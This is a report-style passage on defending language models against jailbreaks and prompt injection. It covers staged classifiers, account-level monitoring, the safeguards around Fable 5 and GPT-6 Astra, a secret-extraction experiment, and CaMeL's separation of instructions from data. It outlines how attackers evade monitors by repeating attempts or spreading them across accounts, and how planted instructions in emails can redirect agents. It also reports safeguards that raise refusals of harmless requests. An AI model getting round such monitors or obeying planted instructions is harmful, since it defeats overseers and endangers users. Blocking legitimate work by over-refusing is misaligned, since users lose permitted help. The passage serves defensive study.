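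The first check limits how many attacks the whole system can catch, because later checks never examine the requests it judges safe. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes an early design in which a classifier decided which prompts needed protection. The classifier judged 116 of 300 harmful requests to be safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their first stage to flag far more than the system would finally block.

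Bayoumi and colleagues dropped the first check and applied their defenses to every request. Their final design adds safety instructions to each prompt and has the model reread its reply in a fresh context before releasing it. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 34.0% to 9.7%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama-3.1-8B.

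### Watching an account over time

Attackers given ten attempts beat the same defence on Qwen for 45.0% of the requests. Most of the increase came from repeated attempts rather than from learning how the defence worked. In a sample of 100 requests, attackers who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41. Hiding the replies therefore protects less than limiting the number of attempts, which a provider can do if it notices them.

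Repeated attack attempts are easier to recognise than single ones. If a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a user who sends 600 harmless requests in a month has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm but only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of five or more. An attacker who makes 100 attempts would cause about 20 alarms even if the monitor caught only a fifth of them. A provider could therefore ignore isolated alarms and investigate accounts with five or more in a month.

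Five alarms still don't prove an attack, since about 400 in a million such users would reach five by chance. The true number would be higher, because false alarms cluster on people such as security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, so providers need to look for similar requests across accounts.

This kind of detection requires records. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said one reason was to address attacks spread over many requests. It also said that it would not train new models on the data and would log every time a person looked at it. OpenAI uses an account's record to adjust its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as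 higher risk, and the monitors examine more of the surrounding context for high-risk users.

### The layers around Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Fable 5 is trained to refuse some requests, and it also has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI systems. Anthropic describes the cybersecurity safeguard as a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a separate language model, as in Cunningham and colleagues' design. When a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers it and the app tells the user. For developers who connect their own software to the model, the default is to block the request and return the general category of the reason.

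Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. That rate would be hard to accept if users got a refusal each time. Many of the alarms are false by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers also block a wide "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who finds a small gap then usually reaches only the harmless requests in the margin.

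An alarm during a long task may also come late. On a benchmark of attacks on a browser's software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in that test. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it does not expect them to be perfect. It aims to make breaking them slow and difficult enough that it can detect the attacker before the technique spreads.

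GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rated as having "critical" cybersecurity skill. Its safeguards against misuse combine trained refusals, classifiers that read text or activations, and later review of stored traffic. Other classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions for anything the user did not authorise, since an agent can cause damage even when its user means no harm. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all outside use in which Astra has tools, and it uses a significant amount of computation.

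When that monitor raises an alarm in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the system may ask the user to review the action before it continues. In other companies' software, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that do not seem related to security. Its launch announcements do not include a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot estimate how many interruptions are justified. Monitors can also be fooled, because they are models too.

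### Repair after a first break

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to US export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access 19 days later, on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocks the technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during coding and debugging.

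Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so this break probably gave attackers little. But the quick repair also blocks some harmless work, and if developers add another such classifier for every new technique, the model can gradually become less useful. Developers can later narrow the classifiers with better training examples, as Anthropic says it will.

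To repair a weakness quickly, a developer first needs a report of the attack. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a similar response programme. A developer that stores traffic should also be able to search it for other accounts that used the technique before the repair. Generating many variations of the reported attack and training on them may stop some similar attacks, but UK AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6, which suggests that others will still work.

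### Checking replies outside the model

A much simpler monitor did very well in one experiment. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put an access token, a database ID and a code into Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions, with the model's built-in safety filters off. An attacking model tried to extract these secrets, sending ten prompts per round and revising them between rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect the secrets failed within 300 rounds, as did an input filter.

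The only setups that prevented all leaks included an output filter, written in ordinary program code, that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This appears to be the total for each setup, because they tested the filter alone and with all the other defences, running each setup three times with 5,000 attacks per run. An attacker cannot persuade the filter to ignore its rule, because it only compares strings of characters.

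However, the researchers also measured leaks by looking for exact matches, so the filter removed nearly everything their test could count. A reply that revealed a secret in different words would have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. They tested only single messages and did not report how often the filter blocked harmless replies. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

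Leaks of a known secret are also unusually easy to check for, because the program can hold the exact text that must not appear. No such list exists for dangerous chemistry, bad advice or fraudulent payments. The experiment supports using fixed rules wherever a developer can state exactly what must never leave the system. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, so that it cannot reveal them, and leaving sensitive operations to separate software.

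### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The same reasoning applies to an agent's actions. The principle of least privilege, long used in computer security, gives each program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read messages but not to send, delete or mark them. With read-only access, a planted instruction can still distort the summary, but it cannot make the assistant forward the inbox to a stranger. A coding agent can work on a copy of the code in an isolated environment, with access to only a few approved websites. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when an attack on the model succeeds completely.

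Restricting an agent's access also limits what it can do. A user who wants one assistant to read email, book travel and pay bills has to give it access to all three, and a malicious email could then make it misuse the payment tool. Developers can reduce this risk by having access expire after each task, but the user then has to grant it again for the next one.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions lets an agent keep more of its abilities. It works best for rare steps that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. If an agent asks 50 times a day and nearly every request is legitimate, people will start to approve without reading, just as reviewers tire of false alarms. Ordinary software should fill in the recipient and amount in the confirmation from the pending action, because a deceived agent could write a reassuring description of a fraudulent payment.

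CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates instructions from untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay yesterday's invoice from the plumber. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the two values. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against fixed rules before any action.

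An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the invoice. The invoice can still contain a false account number, so a rule could require confirmation for payments to any account the user has not saved. CaMeL also does not prevent false information from reaching the user. For example, a web page can still mislead the model that summarises it.

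On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The loss is larger for work that nobody can plan in advance. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the right steps depend on text that the planning model must not read. Either the agent has to ask the user what to do, or the developer has to let the email influence the plan and give up part of the protection.
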